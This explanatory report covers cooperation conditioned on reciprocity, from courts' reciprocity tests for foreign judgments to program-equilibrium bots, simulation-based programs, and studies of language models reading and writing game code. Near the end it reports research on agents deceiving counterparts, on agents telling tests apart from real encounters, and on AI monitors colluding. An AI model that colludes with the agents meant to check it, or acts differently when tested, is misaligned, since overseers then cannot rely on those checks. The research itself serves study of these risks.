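# Cooperating only with those who reciprocate: AI agents and the record of legal reciprocity tests

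## What it means to cooperate only with those who reciprocate

A reciprocity condition is a rule that one party cooperates with another only if the other would do the same or already has. Courts in several countries apply such a rule when someone asks them to enforce a foreign court's money judgment. More recently, researchers in game theory and computer science have proposed reciprocity conditions for AI agents, which are software systems that act for a person or organization (the agent's principal).

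The AI proposals respond to a worry about how agents with different owners will deal with each other. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde imagines a platform where agents from different providers, serving users with different goals, buy services from one another, share resources and negotiate agreements. The platform's designer may have little control over the agents' objectives. An agent that cooperates with everyone there will sometimes give up something of value and get nothing back, while an agent that never cooperates will lose every deal that requires trust. A reciprocity condition would let an agent cooperate selectively, provided it can tell who would reciprocate. Making that judgment is much of the difficulty for courts as well as for software.

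### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Historians usually credit its discovery to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Suppose that agents A and B each hold a dataset the other wants. Each sends either an accurate copy (cooperation) or a worthless one (defection). Each must choose before seeing what the other sent, and the two will never meet again. With the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in 1984, now a common choice, the outcomes are as follows, with A's payoff first:

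| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, which game theorists call strict dominance. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes, the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Other numbers give the same result as long as a player gets the most from defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least from cooperating with a defector.

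The argument compares A's two options while holding B's choice fixed. If B would instead cooperate when A did and defect when A did, the outcomes in which only one of them cooperates would be impossible, and A would be choosing between 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Conditional cooperation is an attempt to make B's choice depend on A's in this way.

Without information about their partners, current language models mostly defect, in line with the dominance argument. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played each other in the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. When the models met only once, the recent ones always defected, with or without their reasoning mode switched on. On a scale where 0 is the outcome of universal defection and 1 that of full cooperation, the average across all six was 0.072. *CoopEval* attributes the little cooperation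 there was to one older model, GPT-4o. The models had no information about their partners in these games, so the results don't show how they would use it.

### Three ways to treat a counterpart

The simplest policy is unconditional cooperation. It earns 3 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector. Any player that recognizes an unconditional cooperator can defect and earn 5 without facing retaliation.

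A second policy is to base cooperation on the other player's past conduct. Its best-known form, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments but came fourteenth of fifty in a later tournament on similar terms. Its success depends a good deal on who else is playing.

Tit-for-tat also sustains cooperation only if the players are likely enough to meet again. If the chance of another meeting after each round is *p*, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat player earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting every time earns 5 once and 1 a round afterwards, which is no better if *p* is at least 1/2. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *p*²). This is no better than steady cooperation once *p* reaches 2/3,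 so with these payoffs tit-for-tat can keep a self-interested partner cooperating only if the chance of another round is at least two in three. In a single meeting, tit-for-tat has no earlier move to copy, so it cooperates and does exactly as well as an unconditional cooperator.

Mistakes also hurt tit-for-tat. If two tit-for-tat players each have a small chance of making the wrong move, one slip sets off a long run of alternating retaliation. Over a long game, their average score per round falls from 3 to 2.25, which is what two players flipping coins would get.

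An agent meeting a stranger can still look at how the stranger has treated others. Biologists and game theorists call this indirect reciprocity, and online marketplaces rely on it when they show buyers a seller's ratings. Language models seem to use it poorly. In the *CoopEval* games, repeated play with the same partner raised the average score to 0.587, while new partners with a visible record raised it only to 0.321. The models' written reasoning also included doubts about the other players' intentions far more often when they had records to interpret than under any other arrangement. Tewolde cautions that presenting the records differently might work better.

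The remaining policy is to admit only counterparts with the right disposition, where a disposition is what an agent would do across possible situations, as distinct from what it has done so far. The philosopher David Gauthier gave the idea its best-known defense in *Morals by Agreement*. In the summary that MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, gives of the argument, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally "with those similarly disposed", because an agent that has it gets more out of dealing with them than it could in any other practicable way. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, the policy is to cooperate if the other player would cooperate in return, and otherwise to defect. An agent of this kind is a reciprocator: it cooperates with those it judges will cooperate with it, and with no one else. If everyone judges correctly, a single meeting pays as follows:

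| Agent's policy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reciprocate** | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The reciprocator never ends up with 0, and it gets 3 with another reciprocator, where a defector would get 1. It gives up only the extra 2 points it could get by defecting against unconditional cooperators. Peter Danielson, another philosopher, favored a harsher rule, under which an agent cooperates only if the other would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection. An agent following this rule defects against unconditional cooperators, so it gets the extra 2 points and they get 0.

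### Why a disposition is hard to establish

The figures in the last row of that table hold only if players correctly judge what the other player would do, and conduct alone is weak evidence of that. Strangers have no shared history. Even a long history can mislead, because an unbroken run of mutual cooperation looks the same whether the partner cooperates unconditionally, plays tit-for-tat, or would retaliate forever after a single defection. These partners would act differently only after a defection, which has not yet happened. A partner waiting for a prize large enough to be worth stealing would also have the same record.

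Stated intentions are not much better, because once A has committed to cooperating, B gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. B therefore has a reason to announce a cooperative disposition and then defect. Danielson responded by treating the disposition as an algorithm that fixes what the player does, rather than an intention the player may revise. In work on program equilibrium, the players are literally programs that can read each other's code.

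Gauthier made the milder assumption that people are at least "translucent", meaning that others can often predict what they will do. This report's word for that property is legibility, meaning how reliably others can read an agent's disposition from what it shows them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act. A country's disposition toward foreign court rulings ought to be especially easy to read, because much of it is written down in statutes and published decisions.

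### The same condition in court

Suppose a French firm sells machinery to a customer who does not pay. The firm sues in Paris and wins a judgment for two million euros, but the customer's only remaining money is in a bank account in another country. The firm asks a court there to recognize the judgment, which means accepting the Paris ruling as binding without trying the case again. If the court recognizes it, the firm can collect from the account.

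The second court need not agree unless a treaty requires it. In *Hilton v. Guyot*, the 1895 U.S. Supreme Court decision that put a reciprocity condition into American law, Justice Horace Gray wrote that no law has force of its own beyond its sovereign's borders. A court that honors a foreign ruling does so out of comity, a deference to another state that international law does not require but that courts treat as more than a courtesy. Courts can attach conditions to comity, and the court in the example does. Before looking further at the firm's claim, it asks whether a French court would enforce the second court's judgments if the positions were reversed, and it turns the firm away if the answer is no.

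That refusal harms the firm, although the firm does not control French law and may have done nothing but win its case. Its only option is to litigate the whole dispute again in the second country. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Reciprocity and the Hague Judgments Convention* counts this among the main drawbacks of such rules, along with requiring judges to predict what a foreign court would do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player who is refused is the one whose disposition prompted the refusal. In lawsuits they are different parties, and the same may be true with AI agents, since a user whose agent fails a reciprocity test loses the deal even if the developer alone decided how the agent behaves.

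The reasons for having the condition differ too. A reciprocator in the prisoner's dilemma protects itself from a payoff of 0. The court in the example faces no comparable loss, because the money would come from a debtor who a competent tribunal has found owes it. Supporters of reciprocity in this field argue instead that it is fair between states and that it creates leverage, since France may change its rules if French judgments go uncollected abroad.

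### Two kinds of error

A court or an agent that applies a reciprocity condition can make two mistakes. It can turn away a counterpart that would have reciprocated (wrongful refusal) or cooperate with one that does not reciprocate (wrongful acceptance).

Under the payoffs above, if a refusal leads both sides to defect, an agent that wrongly refuses a reciprocator gets 1 instead of 3, and an agent that wrongly accepts a defector gets 0 instead of 1. If the agent thinks a stranger is a reciprocator with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from accepting and 1 from refusing, so it does better to accept whenever *q* is above one third. This threshold is low because an exploited agent loses only 1 point. If cooperating with a defector yielded −10 instead of 0, the agent would need to be about 85 percent sure that the stranger was a reciprocator.

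In court, a wrongful refusal would harm the French firm, which would have to start over. A wrongful acceptance would mainly deprive the court's own country of a chance to put pressure on France. A judge has no common unit for comparing these harms.

### The four choices in every reciprocity test

Anyone who writes a reciprocity condition, for a court or for a piece of software, has to settle four things:

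- what counts as reciprocation
- who must prove it
- what evidence is acceptable
- what happens when the answer is unknown

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, examined all four when it considered a federal statute on foreign judgments. In *Professor Linda Silberman as Private International Law Diplomat*, Trooboff (2024) describes the drafts and the debate over them.

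A court can require a past case in which the foreign country enforced a judgment from the court's own country (precedent-based reciprocity), or it can ask whether the foreign country's law would allow enforcement, with or without a past case (law-based reciprocity). The choice is similar to whether to judge an agent by its conduct or by its disposition. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*, the five American states that still list lack of reciprocity as a general ground for refusal look at how the other country generally treats American judgments, or would be likely to treat a similar one, and do not require a past case.

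The scope of reciprocity can also be unclear. The institute's 2002 draft referred to enforcement in "comparable circumstances", and Michael Gruson, who opposed it at that year's meeting, called the test unworkable because nobody could tell whether it meant reciprocity in general or for the specific kind of judgment at hand. The objection has some force, because whether the United States reciprocates depends on the kind of judgment. American courts readily enforce many foreign money judgments, but a federal statute forbids them to enforce foreign defamation judgments unless the defendant would also have lost under American constitutional standards.

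The burden of proof decides which side loses when neither side proves whether reciprocity exists. If the French firm bears the burden, the court won't enforce its judgment unless the firm proves that French courts would reciprocate, so wrongful refusals are more likely. Placing the burden on the debtor makes wrongful acceptance more likely, because the court will enforce the judgment unless the debtor proves that French courts would not reciprocate. The institute's final proposal, which Congress never enacted, put the burden on the party resisting enforcement.

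One version in the 2002 draft also held that party to a high standard of evidence, requiring "clear and convincing" proof that the foreign country would not enforce an American judgment. Trooboff notes that this could be slow and expensive to prove. Litigants commonly hire experts to testify about foreign law, and they may have to pay for the same inquiry again in each new case. Under the other version, the State Department would have kept a list of countries that enforce American judgments and a list of those that do not, sparing litigants much of this work and expense. Courts would have recognized judgments from countries on the first list, barring some other objection, and refused judgments from countries on the second.

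Some countries would have been on neither list. For them, the draft left the judge to decide the question afresh. It offered the institute's members two options for the burden of proof, which could fall on either the party resisting enforcement or the party seeking it. That choice could decide the case when a judgment came from a country whose statutes were unclear and whose courts had never considered an American judgment.

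## Programs that cooperate after proving or simulating the other's choice

A court can only predict what a foreign court would do, but a computer program could, in principle, read its counterpart's complete instructions, or source code, before acting. Game theorists study this possibility with program games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. The game is played only once, so nobody can retaliate later. If no player could gain by submitting a different program, the programs form a program equilibrium. Unless stated otherwise, the payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0.

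### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that sustains cooperation compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) traces the idea to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein used it in 1998, and Moshe Tennenholtz used it in the 2004 paper that named program equilibrium.

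If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove a more general result, of a type game theorists call a folk theorem. In any game, players can sustain every outcome they could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets at least what they could secure against opponents trying to minimize their payoff.

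But the program compares only text. Suppose B's developer adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips, as in an example from Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The comment doesn't change the policy, but the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and both players get 1. The programs would also defect if two teams wrote the same rule in different programming languages. A developer could add a list of approved variants, but someone would have to choose them in advance, and the program still couldn't assess a program that isn't on the list.

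### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted a program that would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. An obvious method is to run the other program, but if both programs do that, each run starts another and neither finishes.

The program FairBot cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which logicians can also encode statements about programs. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

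It is harder to see what happens when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, which seems to leave both waiting. The answer comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the statement "PA has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

In words, if PA can prove that P is true if it is provable in PA, then PA can prove P. Anyone who trusts PA accepts □P → P for every P, but according to the theorem PA can prove it only when it can prove P. If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that PA is consistent. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

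The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to its own provability. Logicians know how to construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then P", or Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P). The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then PA proves □Ψ → P, because that is what Ψ means. PA also proves □Ψ, since it can check the proof. Putting these together, PA proves P. So □Ψ → □P.
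2. The theorem assumes □P → P. Combined with line 1, this gives □Ψ → P.
3. Line 2 is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, PA proves □Ψ, and line 2 then gives P.

Now take two FairBots. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A, because each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other will.
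2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), which combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof that both cooperate also yields a proof about each one.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in the place of P.

A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved it in an unpublished draft. The same reasoning does not produce mutual defection, because FairBot needs a proof only to cooperate and defects when there is none. The argument also does not depend on how either developer wrote the code, so two FairBots in different programming languages still cooperate. They can also rely on somewhat different axioms.

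### Programs that also test for unconditional cooperation

FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, because PA can easily prove that such a program will cooperate with FairBot, and FairBot checks nothing else. FairBot scores 3 in that match but would have scored 5 by defecting.

PrudentBot, from the same paper, adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests. PrudentBot's rule is close to the harsher one that Danielson favored.

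PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for the second test. Suppose its opponent is FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects. But to show that no proof of the opposite exists, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PrudentBot therefore searches for a proof in PA+1 instead, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

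To cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator, a program of this general type must check how its opponent treats some other program. Barasz and colleagues proved that checking only how the opponent treats the program itself is not enough. Once FairBot's cooperation is provable, that check cannot distinguish the two opponents.

The paper uses a deliberately silly example to defend exploiting unconditional cooperators. A cold virus could mutate and make its host much sicker but almost never does, so it is in effect cooperating, yet nobody feels obliged to return the favor by infecting friends. This seems right about viruses but is less persuasive about an AI agent whose owner has set it to be helpful to everyone, since PrudentBot would leave that owner with a payoff of 0.

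Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, suggest that programs like PrudentBot could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would make it harder for unconditional defectors to survive.

No program, including FairBot and PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because somebody can always write an opponent that rewards strange behavior. For example, TrollBot, in the 2014 paper, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

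### Limits on proof length

FairBot cannot run as described, because no general procedure can settle whether a statement has a proof. A version that can run must limit its search. Critch and colleagues study programs that check every possible proof up to *k* characters long. One of these, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), is FairBot with this length limit. Another, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

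When no proof within the length limit shows whether the opponent will cooperate or defect, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The limit can decide the outcome even against a trivial opponent. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof that it defects is longer than 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

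When *k* is large, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD looks like the more generous program. The 2022 paper derives both results from a version of Löb's theorem that Critch had proved for proofs of limited length. A proof that two CUPODs will defect would itself cause them to defect, and the theorem guarantees that a short enough proof exists. Of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty asked what DUPOC would do against itself, around 95 percent guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

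A related program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too". Two copies of this program also cooperate, even though each is willing to do so only if the other does. Critch and colleagues think that institutions could use the same logic. They sketch an affidavit for two organizations that have inspected each other and that each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will. The affidavit contains only a prediction that both will cooperate, which their policies then make true. This works only if both already have such policies and can verify them. Courts cannot break a deadlock this way when each waits for a past case of enforcement by the other, as China and Japan found.

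The outcome when DUPOC meets CUPOD had been an open question. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length, and checked the result in the proof-checking language Lean. In their argument, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, and the same swap turns any proof in their system into another of equal length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. At the payoffs used here, DUPOC's owner gets 5 and CUPOD's gets 0.

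DUPOC thus defects against a program that was going to cooperate. CUPOD cooperates only because its own search for a proof fails, and that failure can be surprisingly hard to prove. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a program that searches for a proof, up to *k* characters long, that it will itself defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So it defects, but no proof that it does so fits within *k* characters.

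This obstacle also hinders a practical PrudentBot, which must show that an opponent such as FairBot finds no proof when it faces DefectBot. Stronger axioms no longer get around the problem once proofs have a length limit. Whether the required proof fits within that limit depends on an unsolved question in logic.

Even experts can misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues describe one that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect", and they leave it as an easy exercise to show that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues showed that it defects instead. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so the program defects if it can prove that it will not cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The program defects against a harmless opponent because its author used a logical "if" to express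 a claim about what the other side would do.

Proof-based programs require the other program to be legible as well as cooperative. Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC will not cooperate with a program whose code is too tangled for it to analyze, even if that program would cooperate. This may be the biggest practical limitation, because the time needed to check all possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Trying the most likely proofs first would help when both programs are simple, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. This is one reason to ask whether language models could read and judge code informally.

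### Simulating the other program

A program can simulate the other program instead of proving what it will do, provided that the chain of simulations ends. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) ends the chain with a simple program called the *ε*-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, until one run cooperates without simulating the other program. Each earlier run then copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

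The program resembles tit-for-tat, except that the "rounds" take place inside simulations, before the only real move.

Unlike FairBot and PrudentBot, the *ε*-grounded FairBot loses a little to an unconditional defector, because it cooperates with probability *ε* without first checking its opponent's choice. The defector gets 5 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5*ε* + (1 − *ε*) = 1 + 4*ε*, while the *ε*-grounded FairBot averages 1 − *ε*. With *ε* at 0.05, the defector averages 1.2 and the *ε*-grounded FairBot 0.95, compared with 1 each if both had defected.

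A defector's 1 + 4*ε* is less than the 3 it could have had from mutual cooperation as long as *ε* is below 1/2. But an opponent might do better by defecting only now and then. Suppose it defects with probability *d* each time anyone runs it. The *ε*-grounded FairBot then defects with probability (1 − *ε*)*d*, and the opponent's average payoff works out to

3 − (1 − 3*ε*)*d* − (1 − *ε*)*d*².

Setting *d* to 1 gives 1 + 4*ε*, the payoff for always defecting. For small *d* the last term is negligible, so occasional defection gives the opponent more than 3 if 1 − 3*ε* is negative, that is, if *ε* is above 1/3. If *ε* is 1/3 or less, no value of *d* does. With *ε* at 0.4, always defecting gives the opponent 2.6, but defecting one time in six gives slightly more than 3. Oesterheld's limit is 2/3 rather than 1/3 because the payoff for defecting against a cooperator in that paper is 4 instead of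 5.

A small *ε* limits exploitation but lengthens the computation. When two of these programs meet, each one's run contains an average of (1 − *ε*)/*ε* nested simulations. If *ε* is 0.05, the average is 19, and about 0.6 percent of runs reach a depth of 100. If each simulation meant running a large AI model, that could take a lot of computing power.

With more than two players, the method can fail because the number of simulations can grow without end. If every program simulates two others with probability 1 − *ε*, each simulation starts 2 − 2*ε* new ones on average, which is 1.9 when *ε* = 0.05.

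A program that simulates just one of the others, chosen at random, may not be able to identify whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example with three players. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3 points, or defect, which gives 8 points to the defector alone. Player 1 can take 3 points from one of them and give them to the other. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. If only player 2 defects, it gets 11, or 8 if player 1 punishes it. Deterring player 2 requires player 3 to retaliate by defecting as well, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and finds that it defects, the simulation may not show whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3.

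Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *ε*. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating the others. Otherwise it simulates all the programs on the same list with some of the first numbers removed, which lowers their count. The counts keep falling until they reach zero and the process stops. The simulations also produce a history of rounds, which shows which program defected first.

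With such a shared list, simulation can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than it could secure against hostile opponents. Without one, simulation can still sustain cooperation in the three-player example, but Cooper and colleagues proved that it can't sustain every outcome that exact matching can. They leave open exactly which outcomes it can sustain without the list. Someone would have to supply the list, which may be difficult if the agents belong to rival companies.

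### Which of these programs cooperate with one another

Developers may choose different methods, so a FairBot that could cooperate only with other FairBots would have much the same problem as the exact-match program. Oesterheld checked the main pairs and found that only the exact-match program cooperates with none of the others. FairBot, PrudentBot, the *ε*-grounded FairBot and the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other will too" all cooperate with one another, and every pair is a program equilibrium.

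FairBot and the *ε*-grounded version also cooperate with each other, and the proof is again short. If there is a proof that the *ε*-grounded program cooperates, then FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the *ε*-grounded program does too, whether it copies FairBot's choice or cooperates without simulating FairBot. It is therefore provable that if there is a proof that the *ε*-grounded program cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

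PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the *ε*-grounded program, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and so fails a test that requires certain defection. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot accepts an opponent whose probability of defecting against DefectBot meets a set threshold. For the *ε*-grounded program to pass, the threshold can be no higher than 1 − *ε*, or 95 percent when *ε* is 0.05. With a threshold of 99 percent, PrudentBot would defect against it.

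| Program | Cooperates if | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact match** | the two codes are identical | defects | defects | defects |
| **FairBot** | it can prove the other will cooperate | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| **PrudentBot** | it can also prove the other defects against DefectBot | defects | defects | cooperates |
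| ***ε*-grounded FairBot** | the simulated opponent cooperates, or by chance with probability *ε* | cooperates | cooperates with probability *ε* | cooperates |

These results are encouraging, but they concern idealized programs. Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length, which cause the unsolved problems with PrudentBot.

### Cooperating with similar agents

Companies may be unwilling to show each other their agents' code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers agents that see only one number, a noisy measure of how different their policies are. A trusted mediator might supply it, or the agents might be able to tell that their developers started from the same code.

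The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player picks a threshold for its agent. The agent observes the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent, and cooperates if the total is no greater than its own threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate.

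Suppose player A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1. A's agent cooperates only if its error is at most 0.8, so it defects 20 percent of the time. B's agent keeps its threshold of 1 and defects when its error is above 0.9, which happens 10 percent of the time. A's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, so A has no reason to make the change.

This depends on the payoffs. A's agent defects twice as often as B's, so the loss from being defected against must be at least twice the gain from defecting. In the example, the loss is 3 and the gain is 1. With the payoffs used in the rest of this report, the loss is 3 and the gain is 2, so A's average would rise to 3.08 and full cooperation would break down. The type of noise matters too. If mutual cooperation gives each agent only 2, defecting against a cooperator gives 3, and the errors follow a bell curve, the two agents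 cooperate at most half the time in any equilibrium.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves a folk theorem for this setting, showing that a single number measuring how different the agents are can in principle sustain a wide range of outcomes. However, the theorem allows the measure to be chosen to suit the desired outcome. When two randomly initialized agents took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only after the researchers trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

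Any partial view of a counterpart also leaves room for deception. Suppose each player can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if the players don't randomize over programs, the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is then mutual defection, just as it would be if they saw nothing of each other's programs. Testing an agent on sample cases doesn't prevent deception if the agent can tell the samples from real encounters.

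Duclaux and colleagues also see a danger in cooperation. Some safety methods rely on AI agents to check or argue against one another, and those agents could use what they know about each other to collude. In the researchers' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, letting programs learn more about each other increased cooperation, which can be good or bad depending on what the cooperation is for.

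### Two open tournaments

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the online forum LessWrong in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the write-up on the forum, the top three programs scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the other program's code and moved at random. The winner was biased toward defecting, and a commenter said it defected 80 percent of the time.

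Luck had a lot to do with the original rankings. Three entries that always cooperated were functionally identical but scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant later reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores, the original winner, a random program, dropped to third, and the other two random programs dropped to sixth and seventh.

The two programs that led the reruns had shown little conditional cooperation in the original run. The first-place program had defected against everyone except the three unconditional cooperators. The runner-up had never cooperated, although its author had designed it to cooperate with programs that simulated their opponents properly and had expected it to meet more of them.

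The contest also gave entrants reasons to defect that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't. They were competing for rank, so lowering other people's scores helped them. The program that led the reruns waited nine seconds before defecting, because its author hoped that programs trying to simulate it would run out of time and lose a point.

Later work suggests that the mix of programs was part of the problem. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population of eight programs, three of them adapted from the 2013 entries, and let the more successful programs become more common over time. Every run ended in full cooperation. But the researchers chose the programs themselves and included DUPOC, which nobody had entered in working form in 2013 and which appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium they found.

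A forum member called tetronian2 organized a successor in 2014, with different rules. Programs could run each other but not read each other's code, and they played many rounds per match. In 963 of 1,000 runs of the tournament, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with one another throughout. All three simulated their opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection. It is hard to know how much the simulations helped, because repeated play lets programs retaliate without simulating anyone. A variant of tit-for-tat that ran no simulations had the second-highest average score.

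## Language models that read each other's code and written policies

A language model can often work out what a program does by reading it, as a human programmer would, without proving anything. An agent could use one to assess code that is too complex for a proof search. But a model can misread code, and a counterpart can write code to mislead it.

### Predicting cooperation from code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces SPARC, a benchmark of how well models read code of this kind. It contains 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 85 of which make random choices. A model sees a program's code and must predict whether the program would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers found the right answers by running the programs.

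A model might recognize a famous strategy by its name instead of following its logic. To check for this, the researchers made two altered versions of the programs. They masked one by deleting comments and replacing the strategies' names, and obfuscated the other by replacing nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, scoring 88.0 percent on the masked programs and 84.2 percent on the obfuscated ones. It scored 87.6 percent on the originals, so names seem to have helped it little.

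The models did significantly worse on programs that make random choices, partly because even a perfect reader could not be sure what such a program would do. A program that cooperates 95 percent of the time, for example, will cooperate in ten straight rounds only about 60 percent of the time.

If two reciprocators each misread the other 12 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both cooperate in only 77 percent of meetings. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors. But SPARC tests less than a reciprocator needs to know. It doesn't cover how a program treats a defector, so tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator get the same label.

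### Agents that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write the programs. Two agents, both running Kimi-K2, went through ten rounds of writing. In each round, each agent looked at its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy in words and turned it into code. The two programs then played a ten-round match in which each could read the other's current code.

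The researchers told one group of agents simply to maximize their score. They told a second group to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, and a third to mislead the opponent wherever that helped. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Any coin is worth 1 point, but if a player takes one of the opponent's color, the opponent loses 2.

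Agents of all three types generally did best against cooperative agents but exploited them only moderately. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round and much less after that. Yet the agents still responded to each other, since GPT-4o, which the researchers used to classify the programs, found that only 9.9 percent of those from later rounds showed no link to the opponent's previous program. The reading had shifted from the program to the model, which studied the opponent's previous program before writing its own. This makes sense because the programs had only basic tools for searching and parsing text, while the model could interpret what it read. An agent that meets a stranger only once can't do this, because it has no earlier program to study.

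Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. They suggest that cooperation may do better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write, whereas the Coin Game requires spatial planning.

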